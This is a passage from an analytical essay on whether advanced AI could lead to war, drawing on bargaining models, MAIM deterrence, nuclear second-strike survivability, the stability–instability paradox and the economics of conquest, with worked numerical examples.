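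Modest changes in the cost of war do not affect whether the declining state fights here. As long as it could still expect something from a later war, higher costs reduce the value of fighting now and of waiting by the same amount. In that case, it fights if the expected fall in its chance of winning is larger than its rival's present chance. With p1 at 0.7, the rival's present chance is 0.3, so a fall of 0.4 leads to war and a fall of 0.2 does not. In the top row, war would have to cost each side at least 0.4 to keep the peace.

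The result also depends on the assumption that the rising state makes the last offer. If the declining state made that offer instead, it could hold out for 0.4 in the second period, which would bring the value of waiting to 1.4 and remove its reason to fight. An institution that protected a weaker state's bargaining position could therefore prevent a war without changing the military balance.

Smaller shifts in power become dangerous if they last longer. Suppose the two states are evenly matched now, war costs each side 0.1, and there are ten later periods instead of one. A fall in the declining state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.44 would be enough to make it fight, because war now would be worth 5.4 and waiting at most 5.3. How long an AI lead lasts may matter as much as how large it is.

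### How large a shift AI could cause

Preventive war is war that a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's model to superintelligence. It finds a significant risk of war before any state develops such a system, mainly because of the commitment problem. (The essay calls this pre-emptive war, as Brundage does, although pre-emption usually means answering an attack that seems imminent.)

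A state that already had AGI might also attack to keep others from catching up. Burdette and Demelash ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether states might fight to secure AGI's advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals.

There are good reasons to expect a smaller or slower shift. Karl Mueller thinks integrating AGI widely into economies and armed forces would take more than a few years, which would give rivals time to respond. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the United States and China to reach each milestone at about the same time. They add that nobody would know how large a temporary lead was or how long it would last, so the leader would have less reason to gamble on it. Fearon argues that AGI would not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear states, so even a far richer and better-armed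 state could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. In the two-period example, this means c stays high, as in the second row of the table, where the large shift in power doesn't lead to war.

However, leaders act on the shift they expect, and they may be wrong. Karl Mueller argues that stability depends more on what decision-makers believe about AGI than on how close it is or what it can do. Suppose advisers persuade a government that a rival's AI project will reduce the government's later chance of winning to 0.3, when the true figure is 0.5. The table shows that the government would choose war over peace, even though the project had changed nothing on the battlefield. Experts convened by RAND raised a similar worry in 2018, warning that faster AI analysis could convince countries that their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise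 the Risks of Nuclear War*.

Companies that want investment have a strong incentive to exaggerate what AGI will do. Mueller advises the leader in the AGI race not to oversell AGI's military potential, but he admits that the American government has little influence over the claims made about AGI compared with the country's technology firms.

States that feared a rival's rise have sometimes held back from preventive war and sometimes started one. The United States knew that its nuclear monopoly would not last, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States attacked neither country, and both became nuclear powers. But Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state whose strategic desperation led it into a disastrous war.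 A government that thinks it is about to lose its place as a great power may accept terrible odds, and some leaders could see a rival's AGI as that kind of threat.

### Attacks on a rival's AI programme

A government that fears a rival's AI programme could attack the programme without invading the country. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence based on this possibility. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

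Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power would simply wait while a rival built superintelligence. The rival could dominate everyone else, perhaps indefinitely, if it kept control of the system, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. Other states would therefore have reason to sabotage the project, and a government that expected sabotage would have less reason to start. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

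Hendrycks and colleagues describe attacks that become steadily more severe. Spies would find out what the rival was building. Hackers or insiders might then quietly corrupt the training data or the model, much as the Stuxnet computer worm sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. If quiet methods failed, a state could openly attack the data centre's cooling system or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. Training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so a developer might mistake sabotage for an ordinary failure.

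They also claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect this standoff to remain stable without effort. They recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, place large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. The last idea follows the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial data centre by mistake.

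In the two-period example, MAIM works by preventing the shift in power. If the threat of sabotage keeps the declining state's later chance of winning at 0.5 instead of letting it fall to 0.3, that state no longer has a reason to go to war. AI would then have created a new source of restraint. But the threat has to be believable, and carrying it out must not start the war it was supposed to prevent.

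*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat is not credible. It says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, that intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The objection about targets is strongest if several companies are close to building the same system, because an attacker would have to stop all of them. It is weaker if a government gathers its best chips and researchers in one place, the kind of project Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind.

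Better security could make MAIM riskier. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. But governments have good reasons to want that security. Brundage recommends it to stop criminals and smaller states from stealing powerful models, and he thinks the United States and China might even benefit from each other's AI security.

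Deterrence also fails if the other side isn't worried. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, assumes that China will watch American AI closely and can probably see inside American projects. But it notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Leaders who doubt this would have little reason to attack. That reduces the risk of preventive war, but it also removes the restraint that MAIM is meant to provide. Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to put the technology to better use.

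MAIM is more convincing as an account of why rivals would spy on and quietly sabotage each other's projects than as a guarantee against open war. Mueller thinks that major wars will remain the easiest to deter, because the damage they would do is obvious, and that limited attacks will be harder to prevent. An attacker may expect to stay anonymous, in which case threats of retaliation won't deter it. A state that is losing the race might even accept retaliation in kind, because its own AI programme is weaker than the one it would damage. Small attacks can also grow into larger conflicts.

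Mueller sets out several ways to discourage preventive attacks. A state can protect its AI industry with defences and spare capacity so that an attack would achieve little, threaten punishment severe enough to outweigh the gains from an attack, or reassure its rival so that living with the new technology looks better than fighting. These methods can conflict. A state can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. He sees fewer drawbacks in learning to identify who carried out covert attacks, and in resilience measures that threaten no one else.

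In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever military capabilities its rivals gain from AI, rather than try to win the race or restrict it. In the two-period example, this raises p2 without an attack on anyone. A state confident of surviving a rival's breakthrough has less reason to prevent it. Resilience is a better basis for peace than sabotage if the countermeasures work, but a government can't be sure they will work against a technology that doesn't exist yet.

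### Six pathways to war

AI could also lead to war in ways other than a fight over AGI itself. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, by Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, July 2025), examines six pathways, which RAND summarises on its site. Most of them correspond to a change in some part of the bargaining model.

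| Pathway | How it could lead to war | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the balance of power | AI gives a state military or economic advantages, and its leaders see new opportunities for aggression | Higher p for one side |
| Preventive war | Leaders attack to stop a rival from gaining a large advantage | Lower expected p2 |
| Cheaper aggression | AI reduces the human and material costs of fighting | Lower c |
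| Unrest at home | AI disrupts the economy and society, and leaders look for an enemy abroad | Leaders gain from war itself |
| Accident | AI takes military action that nobody intended | Fighting starts before any bargaining |
| Distorted decisions | Software gives leaders wrong or very hawkish advice | Wrong estimates of p or c |

The RAND researchers consider all of these unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises and avoid escalation, and nuclear deterrence discourages aggression. Institutions, human oversight and established ways of managing crises limit the risk further.

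In the bargaining model, a shift in the balance of power need not cause war. A stronger state can demand a better deal, and its rival will usually prefer to concede something rather than fight. This argument is less reassuring about preventive war, because a declining state fears what its rival will demand later and can't rely on any promise made today. The best answer researchers have offered is nuclear deterrence, which keeps war highly destructive however fast power is shifting.

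Unrest at home is harder to fit into the model, which treats each state as a single decision-maker. A leader who expects to lose office might gain from a war that is bad for the country, and the bargaining range shrinks if the leader suffers little of the harm. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* raises the related possibility that leaders might value national independence too highly to accept the international coordination that very rapid AI progress requires, though it treats such pride as a contributing factor in war rather than a sufficient cause.

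Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. In past crises, leaders had time to learn what had happened and decide whether to respond. The flash war that Brundage fears would not give them that time, so past crises are a poor guide to it, though still a good one wherever people have to approve each step.

In a more recent dissent, *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that existing AI systems could help cause a nuclear war by amplifying leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding them with information during a crisis. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is more hopeful about AI, and its author doesn't expect it to start a nuclear war soon. The two positions are compatible, because a person could order a nuclear strike after relying on bad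 advice from software.

AI might weaken several of the restraints that the RAND researchers rely on for their reassurance. Nuclear weapons will continue to deter war only if states can still retaliate after being attacked, and human oversight will help only if people have the time and information to exercise it. The researchers' conclusion that AI probably won't cause a big war could also be true even if AI seriously increased the risk, because a small yearly risk could double and still be small.

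Changes that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. In the earlier example, the two states could still make a deal if they disagreed by 0.1 about the chance of winning and war cost each of them 0.1, or if they agreed about that chance and war cost each only 0.02. If AI lowered the cost to 0.02 and also made one side overconfident by 0.1, no deal would be acceptable to both.

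## Whether AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

Nuclear deterrence between great powers lasts only as long as each side can retaliate after a nuclear attack. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described three ways to take that ability away. A state could destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or build missile defences that stop whatever the rival fires back. An attacker would probably have to combine these methods, because none is likely to work completely on its own.

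### Missile silos

States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them (in reinforced silos, for example), hiding them, and having more than a rival could destroy. Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology was eroding these protections against counterforce attacks, which target a rival's nuclear forces.

The clearest change is in accuracy. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's summary of their article for *International Security*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about 90% by 2017. Against 200 silos, one warhead each would have left about 182 intact in 1985 and about 20 in 2017. If warheads succeed or fail independently, two per silo at the 2017 rate would leave about two intact, and three per silo would have an 82% chance of destroying them all.

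This improvement came from better navigation and guidance, not from AI, and an attacker doesn't need AI to find silos that never move. But the attack achieves little if the defender has already launched its missiles. A government can launch on warning, which means firing when its sensors report an attack and before any warhead lands. Pimpale (2026) points out in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a missile fired from a submarine on a low, fast path could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which would leave leaders very little time to decide. A state that doesn't want to depend on a decision made that quickly has to hide some of its weapons.

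### Submarines

Winter-Levy explained why submarines are hard to find. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, but the sea distorts sound and is getting noisier as shipping increases. Nuclear-powered submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater.

AI could help find submarines mainly by combining weak evidence from different sensors, which engineers call sensor fusion. A submarine makes a little noise, its steel hull slightly disturbs the surrounding magnetic field, and it may leave a faint wake that satellite radar can pick up. Suppose a submarine is in one of 100,000 patches of ocean, and three sensors each give a reading for one patch that is ten times more likely if the submarine is there. If the sensors' errors are independent, the three readings together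 are 1,000 times more likely. They raise the chance that the submarine is in that patch from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100, so a navy that acted on such readings would chase about 100 false alarms for every real submarine. Two more independent readings of the same strength would raise the chance to about 50%.

Machine learning may also extract more information from each sensor's readings. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) describes a US Navy project that aimed to collect large amounts of ocean data and train software to track targets better than people can. AI could also steer underwater drones that follow a submarine, or monitor sensors in narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom.

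Better software can't make up for missing sensors, though. Horowitz thinks monitoring missile submarines would take so many sensors that navies would also need advances in batteries and miniaturised electronics. Most underwater drones can't stay out for long, and they have trouble reporting back without being detected. To cover a whole ocean, the attacker would also have to put some equipment in waters where its rival could sabotage it.

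Pimpale is more hopeful about searching from space. He proposes large groups of radar satellites to look for wakes and laser satellites to detect submarines up to 200 metres down. But he acknowledges that the wakes are visible only in certain conditions, that the lasers need clear weather, and that only underwater drones could track a submarine consistently. A submarine could also avoid the lasers by diving deeper or staying under cloud.

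At times during the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, according to Lieber and Press. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to the submarines' noise and partly to geography, since they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. A new method of detection could give one side a similar advantage for a few years. But the Soviet Union also had missiles in silos, so finding its submarines was not enough to disarm it. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick that concludes missile submarines are likely to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

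### Mobile launchers and bombers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which can hide under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press argue that better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors would make the same search easier now. Current AI can look through far more images than human analysts could, and can use past movements to predict where a launcher is likely to go next.

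Finding a launcher is only useful if a weapon can reach it before it moves away. A truck that drives at 40 kilometres per hour can travel about 7 kilometres during a ten-minute missile flight, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometres. If the missile takes 30 minutes, the area grows to more than 1,200 square kilometres. Software with data on the local roads and the crew's habits could narrow the search, but it would help much less if the crew chose its route by tossing a coin. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon uses this kind of example to show that even a superintelligent system would lack the information needed to predict everything.

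A bomber on a known airfield is easier to destroy than a submarine or a launcher, so the attacker's main problem is achieving surprise. AI could help by monitoring many airfields for signs that crews are preparing to leave. But Fearon notes that a state can hide its bombers or keep them in the air, and store their bombs in deeply buried depots. A state that fears an attack will probably take some of these precautions before it begins.

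### The odds of destroying everything

To disarm its rival completely, an attacker must destroy every target. If it destroys each of n targets with probability p, and the results are independent, it destroys them all with probability p^n. If the rival has ten submarines and 100 mobile launchers, that probability is p^110.

| Targets | Chance of destroying each | Chance of destroying all |
|---|---|---|
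| 10 submarines | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 100 launchers | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Both groups | | 0.22 |

An attacker this capable would still face a 78% chance that something survived. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

Small changes in these probabilities greatly change the attacker's chance of complete success, so modest improvements in either tracking or hiding could matter a great deal. If AI raised the attacker's chance of destroying each submarine to 0.99 and each launcher to 0.999, the chance of complete success would rise from 22% to 82%. If the defender's countermeasures instead reduced those probabilities to 0.90 and 0.95, it would fall to about 0.2%.

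The calculation assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently, which is unlikely. A single tracking system might find all the submarines or none. Suppose it works against the whole fleet 95% of the time and fails completely the other 5%. Each submarine still has a 95% chance of being found, but the chance of destroying all ten rises from 60% to 95%. When the system fails, however, all ten survive, with up to 2,000 warheads between them.

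Shared failures also limit how much an attacker can gain from better weapons. If there is a one-in-five chance that the defender has fooled the whole tracking system, perhaps by feeding it false data, the attack's chance of success cannot exceed 80%, however accurate the missiles are. The defender faces shared failures too, because one new way to detect submarines might expose its entire fleet. This is a good reason to keep several kinds of nuclear force, since a single breakthrough is unlikely to defeat them all.

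### Missile defence and cyberattack

Missile defence would be most useful after a first strike, when fewer missiles would be left to stop, but it would still have to be almost perfect. If one submarine escaped and fired 200 warheads, and interceptors had a 99% chance of stopping each one, two would get through on average. The chance of stopping them all would be about 13%.

The United States is pursuing interceptors in orbit through Golden Dome, a national missile shield that was still only a plan in mid-2026. Pimpale compares the idea to Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s proposal to keep large numbers of interceptors in space, which the United States abandoned because of its cost. AI could help such a system tell warheads from decoys and assign interceptors to the warheads.

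Fearon doubts that any shield could be close to perfect, because a rival would look for ways around it, such as adding decoys, using missiles that change course unpredictably, or delivering nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia's worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo designed to travel long distances on its own.

An attacker that disabled its rival's command system with a cyberattack would not need to find every weapon, at least for a while. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) accepts that advanced AI might be able to interfere with the systems that transmit launch orders, but notes that the weapons are not networked and can run on old, simple technology. States can also separate their command systems more strictly from other networks. Fearon adds that damage to communications would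 be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before its rival recovered. It would also have to be sure that no commander could launch without hearing from the capital.

### Whether AI could make a disarming strike affordable

Most of what an attacker would need is physically possible but very expensive, and Pimpale thinks AI could lower the cost. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on an extra weapon with what the other side must spend to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side building missiles can afford to keep building for longer. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. A country with a large lead in AI could then buy satellites, drones and interceptors faster than its rival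 could buy new missiles.

The numbers he gives do not fully support this. He imagines the price of an interceptor falling a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only bring it to $1 million, the same price as the missile. He also uses the accounts of two rocket companies, where research makes up 28–48% of spending and administration another 21–22%. Even if AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. To reach a tenfold reduction, the companies would also have to cut the cost of building and launching their rockets by about 70–80%.

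Pimpale also expects production costs to fall. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for design and testing, which AI could make cheaper. But a satellite or drone still has to work in orbit or at sea, and a rival that saw thousands of them being built would have time to respond.

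### Deception and the limits of computation

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that more data will not make a disarming strike reliable. One reason, according to Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), is that some of the data will be wrong because of faulty sensors or deliberate deception. To decide which readings to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of how the rival is deceiving them, and the readings alone cannot confirm that theory.

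Geist's other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets larger. Suppose sensors find 40 objects that look like missile launchers, but 20 are decoys. There are about 138 billion ways to choose which 20 are real. A computer doesn't have to check them all, and extra data can rule many out. But each new reading has to fit with all the others, and Geist argues that in the hardest cases the work grows faster than any computer could keep up with, so the answer might arrive long after the launchers had moved.

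Lin points out that real battles may be easier than these worst cases and computers can often find a nearly correct answer much more quickly. Both points matter in ordinary warfare, where a commander can win without finding every tank. They help an attacker much less in a disarming strike, because a nearly correct answer might miss a submarine. Geist's argument about deception is the stronger of the two, because it would apply even if computers were much faster.

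AI could make that deception more convincing. Geist imagines "fog-of-war machines", which Karadeniz's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2025) describes as systems that combine fake images, false signals and radar deception. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute suggests that a navy could send out underwater drones that imitate its missile submarines. The defender also knows its own forces better than the attacker does. It can simulate repeated attacks on them and change whatever gives them away, while the attacker must plan without knowing what has changed.

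Even a strike that would work might look too risky to order, because nobody could rehearse it. Fearon emphasises that thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform correctly on the same day against an opponent trying to stop them. A simulation could estimate the chance of success, but the estimate would depend on assumptions that only a real attack could test. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that claimed to be completely certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

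Lieber and Press are closer to this position than their argument about vulnerability suggests. They accept that the strongest countries can still deploy forces that would survive an attack, and they expect countries with smaller arsenals to struggle to do so. If a country had one submarine at sea and no other hidden forces, an attacker would need to find only that submarine. Geist and Fearon are more convincing than Lieber and Press about the United States, Russia and China, which have more varied forces and the money to adapt them.

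That judgement depends on how quickly AI advances. If a state developed AGI and turned the AGI's discoveries into working weapons within months, its rival might not have time to build decoys or redesign its submarines. Lalwani said such rapid progress could change her assessment. But the attacker would have to manufacture and deploy whatever its AI designed, and Fearon expects factories, training and organisational disputes to slow this.

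### If a second strike fails, or seems about to

A great power that could disarm another might not need to attack. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the only remaining nuclear power could demand tribute or annex large areas. Great-power war might then stay rare, but the reason would be that the weaker side gave in.

Deterrence might also survive if arsenals became somewhat less secure. According to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, optimists often argue that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to frighten an attacker. A leader with a 95% chance of disarming a rival would still face a 5% chance of losing cities, and few disputes are worth that risk. This argument is strongest in ordinary times, when the leader could do nothing and expect peace to continue.

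It is weaker in a severe crisis, when doing nothing may also be dangerous. Suppose a leader expects to lose 100 cities if the rival strikes first, 90 if their own side strikes first, and none if the crisis passes. Striking first would reduce the expected loss only if the leader thought the rival was more than 90% likely to attack. If better targeting reduced the loss from striking first to 50 cities, the threshold would fall to 50%. Both sides could make the same calculation, so each would have more reason to fear the other. Fearon thinks a planned attack without a preceding crisis is unlikely and worries more about this mutual fear during one.

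States may act on that fear long before anyone can carry out a disarming strike. They could build more missiles, prepare to launch on warning, or let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. Goldstein and Salib add "dead hand" systems, which would launch automatically after an attack or unless someone regularly stopped them. Some of these measures would make retaliation more certain, but they would also make an accidental war more likely. A false alarm is much more dangerous if the government plans to launch before the first warhead lands.

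Horowitz argues that states with more confidence in their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. A government that expects to lose its nuclear weapons within minutes has more reason to let software speed up the decision to launch. If this is right, even exaggerated claims about AI's ability to find submarines could do harm by making governments less confident that they could retaliate.

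Nuclear competition is already increasing without an AI breakthrough. Kimball says in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are upgrading their arsenals and planning to deploy more weapons to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. Lieber and Press warn against further cuts to nuclear arsenals because each cut leaves an attacker fewer targets to destroy. More weapons could make retaliation more secure, but the other side may see them as preparation for a first strike.

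AI may also change little, because better detection and better concealment could roughly cancel out, as they often have before. It could even strengthen deterrence if it helped navies plan less predictable patrols, detect drones following their submarines, or find intruders in their command networks. According to the Modern War Institute essay, this deception would have mixed effects. States unsure about the nuclear balance might build more weapons and spy more aggressively, but they would also have less confidence that a first strike would work.

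Great powers with varied nuclear forces are more likely to fear losing their ability to retaliate than to actually lose it. A rival would have to overcome every layer of protection at once to remove that ability, but leaders will fear losing it if they merely believe the rival might succeed. Quieter submarines, more decoys and more reliable communications are therefore among the most useful countermeasures, because they make retaliation more certain without giving leaders less time to decide.

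### Smaller wars under secure arsenals

Secure nuclear forces may prevent a great-power war but permit smaller ones. If both sides are confident that neither will risk all-out nuclear war, they have less reason to avoid a limited clash. The political scientist Glenn Snyder developed this idea, called the stability–instability paradox, in the 1960s. The British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart had made a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb in 1954.

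Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, distinguishes two versions of the paradox. In the "red-line" model, leaders start small conflicts because they trust the fear of nuclear war to keep them small, which implies that these conflicts carry little nuclear risk. In the "brinkmanship" model, a small conflict has political value because it could get out of control and each side hopes this danger will make the other back down first, which implies that the nuclear risk is high.

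Johnson favours the brinkmanship model. He illustrates it with two fictional crises over Taiwan, in which AI-enabled weapons make the fighting faster and harder to control until someone uses a nuclear weapon. The stories show how escalation could happen, but not how likely it is. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) gives another reason to doubt the red-line model, arguing that deterring nuclear use during a conventional war will be harder than most analysts think.

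The historical evidence for the paradox is limited. The Kargil conflict fits it, since the fighting stayed small, but India and Pakistan might have fought there even without nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller's results give it little support, because they found the extra low-level conflict in pairs of states where only one had nuclear weapons.

Fearon compares conflict between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The state that cares more about the dispute can win even if its army is weaker. A large lead in AI would therefore give a state less power over a rival's most important interests than over places the rival cares less about.

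Those less important places could become more dangerous. Goldstein and Salib expect that a state with AGI could start and win more proxy wars even if nuclear deterrence still protected its rivals' territory. If AI made nuclear forces easier to hide, it could therefore reduce the risk of the largest wars and increase the number of small ones. If it made those forces easier to find, leaders might be more cautious about starting a clash, but once one began, they would have more reason to strike before losing their weapons.

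## Gains from conquest, trade and AI

Nuclear weapons make a great-power war more destructive, but leaders also consider what they could gain from conquest and what trade they would lose. AI might increase the gains by helping an occupier control a captured population with fewer soldiers, and it might reduce the loss of trade by letting countries make at home what they now buy from their rivals.

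### Whether occupiers have profited

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, concluded that a ruthless invader can suppress resistance and force an industrial society to work for it. Many scholars had assumed that conquering a modern country could no longer be profitable, because its people would strike, sabotage factories and fight the occupier. Liberman studied five cases: the German occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, the Japanese empire, the German occupation of Western Europe in the Second World War, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He thought that the occupiers of Belgium, and at first those of the Ruhr, gained little because they were not ruthless enough.

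France in the Second World War is strong evidence for his view. Germany charged the French government 400 million francs a day, far more than the occupation actually cost. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, put the payments at 19.5% of French output in 1940, about 37% in 1941 and 1942, and 55.5% in 1943. The true shares were probably somewhat lower, because official output figures leave out a large black market. The collaborating Vichy government raised the money for Germany through taxes, borrowing and printing money, in roughly equal parts. But the French economy shrank rapidly under this burden, so Germany probably could not have kept taking so much for long.

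Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, found two weaknesses in Liberman's evidence. First, Liberman studied only countries that an invader had conquered and held. This leaves out people who fought off an invasion, as the British did in 1940, and who would probably have been harder to exploit. Second, Eastern Europe, his only case after 1945, seems to have cost the Soviet Union more than it brought in. A RAND study estimated that the Soviet empire cost up to 3% of Soviet output in 1980, with almost two-thirds of that spent in Eastern Europe. In 1988 a report that put the subsidy to these allies at $17 billion a year shocked the Soviet premier.

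Liberman also left out the cost of the invasion itself and the losses from retaliation by other states. He accepted that conquest usually loses money once those are included, so his work doesn't show that a great power would profit from attacking another. His findings do mean that popular resistance may not be enough to make conquest unprofitable. If it isn't, peace depends more on the other losses that war causes.

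### Why a modern economy is hard to seize

Brooks agreed with Liberman that resistance is not inevitable, but argued that the richest economies have changed in ways that leave less for an invader to take, even if nobody resists.

Firms now spread production across many countries. An invader that captured a car industry used to get nearly everything it needed to make cars. Today it might get only a factory that makes transmissions, and would have to make or buy the other parts. It could try to sell the transmissions abroad, but foreign carmakers would soon look for a supplier that was not in a war zone or under sanctions.

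Another change is that more of a rich country's wealth depends on what its people know. An army can carry off grain and machinery, but skilled workers may flee, and the machines they leave behind are worth less without them. Investors are reluctant to fund new products under an occupier that could confiscate the profits. Skilled work is also harder to supervise, because a guard can see whether a miner is digging but not whether an engineer is thinking about a problem, and close supervision tends to discourage new ideas.

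Companies can also buy what armies once had to seize. By 1989, American companies owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations. That gave the United States even less reason to invade Canada than John Mueller had suggested.

Brooks admitted that he could not test his argument directly, because nobody had conquered a highly advanced economy since 1945. His argument also doesn't explain why powerful countries leave oil producers alone, since oil is easy to take and needs few skilled people. *Crude Calculations* (2021) explains this through the conqueror's own productivity, which has opposing effects on the profit from conquest. One effect is that a more productive country gives up more output at home when it sends people and equipment to hold a territory. If AI makes workers more productive, this loss will grow, unless machines also take over the work of the occupation.

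### The occupier's accounts with AI

The occupier's yearly profit is eY − G, where Y is the territory's yearly output, e is the share the occupier takes and G is the yearly cost of the garrison. If the territory produces $500 billion a year, the occupier takes 20% and the garrison costs $150 billion, the occupier loses $50 billion a year.

| Situation | Output ($bn) | Occupier's share ($bn) | Garrison ($bn) | Profit ($bn) |
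|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 500 | 100 | 150 | −50 |
| AI surveillance halves the garrison's cost | 500 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Output also halves as skilled people and suppliers leave | 250 | 50 | 75 | −25 |
| Automation then restores output to 400 | 400 | 80 | 75 | 5 |

Liberman expected information technology, such as miniature microphones, video cameras and computerised records, to help the police more than the resistance. In 1996 somebody still had to listen to the recordings. AI can transcribe conversations, recognise faces and flag unusual movements, so a few officers could watch a whole city. That makes the second row plausible. But if output fell by more than a quarter, from 500 to below 375, the occupier would lose money again.

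The share the occupier can take matters at least as much. At the rate Germany imposed on France in 1941, the occupier in the first row would collect $184 billion and make a $34 billion profit without any AI.

The bottom row of the table weakens Brooks's argument. If AI systems did most of the work of engineers and managers, more of a country's wealth would lie in data centres, power stations and automated factories, which, unlike people, can't flee. But their owners could make them useless. The owners of a data centre could send copies of its AI models abroad and delete the originals. Something similar happened in Kuwait City in 1990, when Iraqi troops searched the banks' computers and found that the money had already been transferred out electronically. A rival that wants the models might also do better to steal them over a network, which needs no garrison.

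Even the $25 billion profit may be too small to justify an invasion. If the war and the sanctions that followed cost the invader $1 trillion, interest at 4% would come to $40 billion a year. For the conquest to be profitable, AI would have to lower the cost of the war as well as the occupation.

### Russia's gains in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a recent test of these calculations. By early 2025, Russia held about 20% of the country. Liberman had argued that conquest could be profitable, but he and the economist Andrew Kosenko concluded in *Russia's Costly Conquest in Ukraine* (2025) that this one probably would not be. They estimated that at most 5 million people remained in the occupied regions, compared with 11.4 million before 2014. Those who stayed tended to be older and less educated. In 2023, Russian subsidies made up 90% of the budgets of the four regions outside Crimea.

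The occupied part of the Donetsk region produced about $3 billion in 2024, less than a fifth of its output under Ukraine. By then Russia had spent more than $200 billion on the war and lost at least $136 billion in export earnings to oil sanctions. Between 120,000 and 200,000 of its soldiers had died. Kosenko and Liberman warn that data from the occupied regions are unreliable and treat their output estimates as upper limits.

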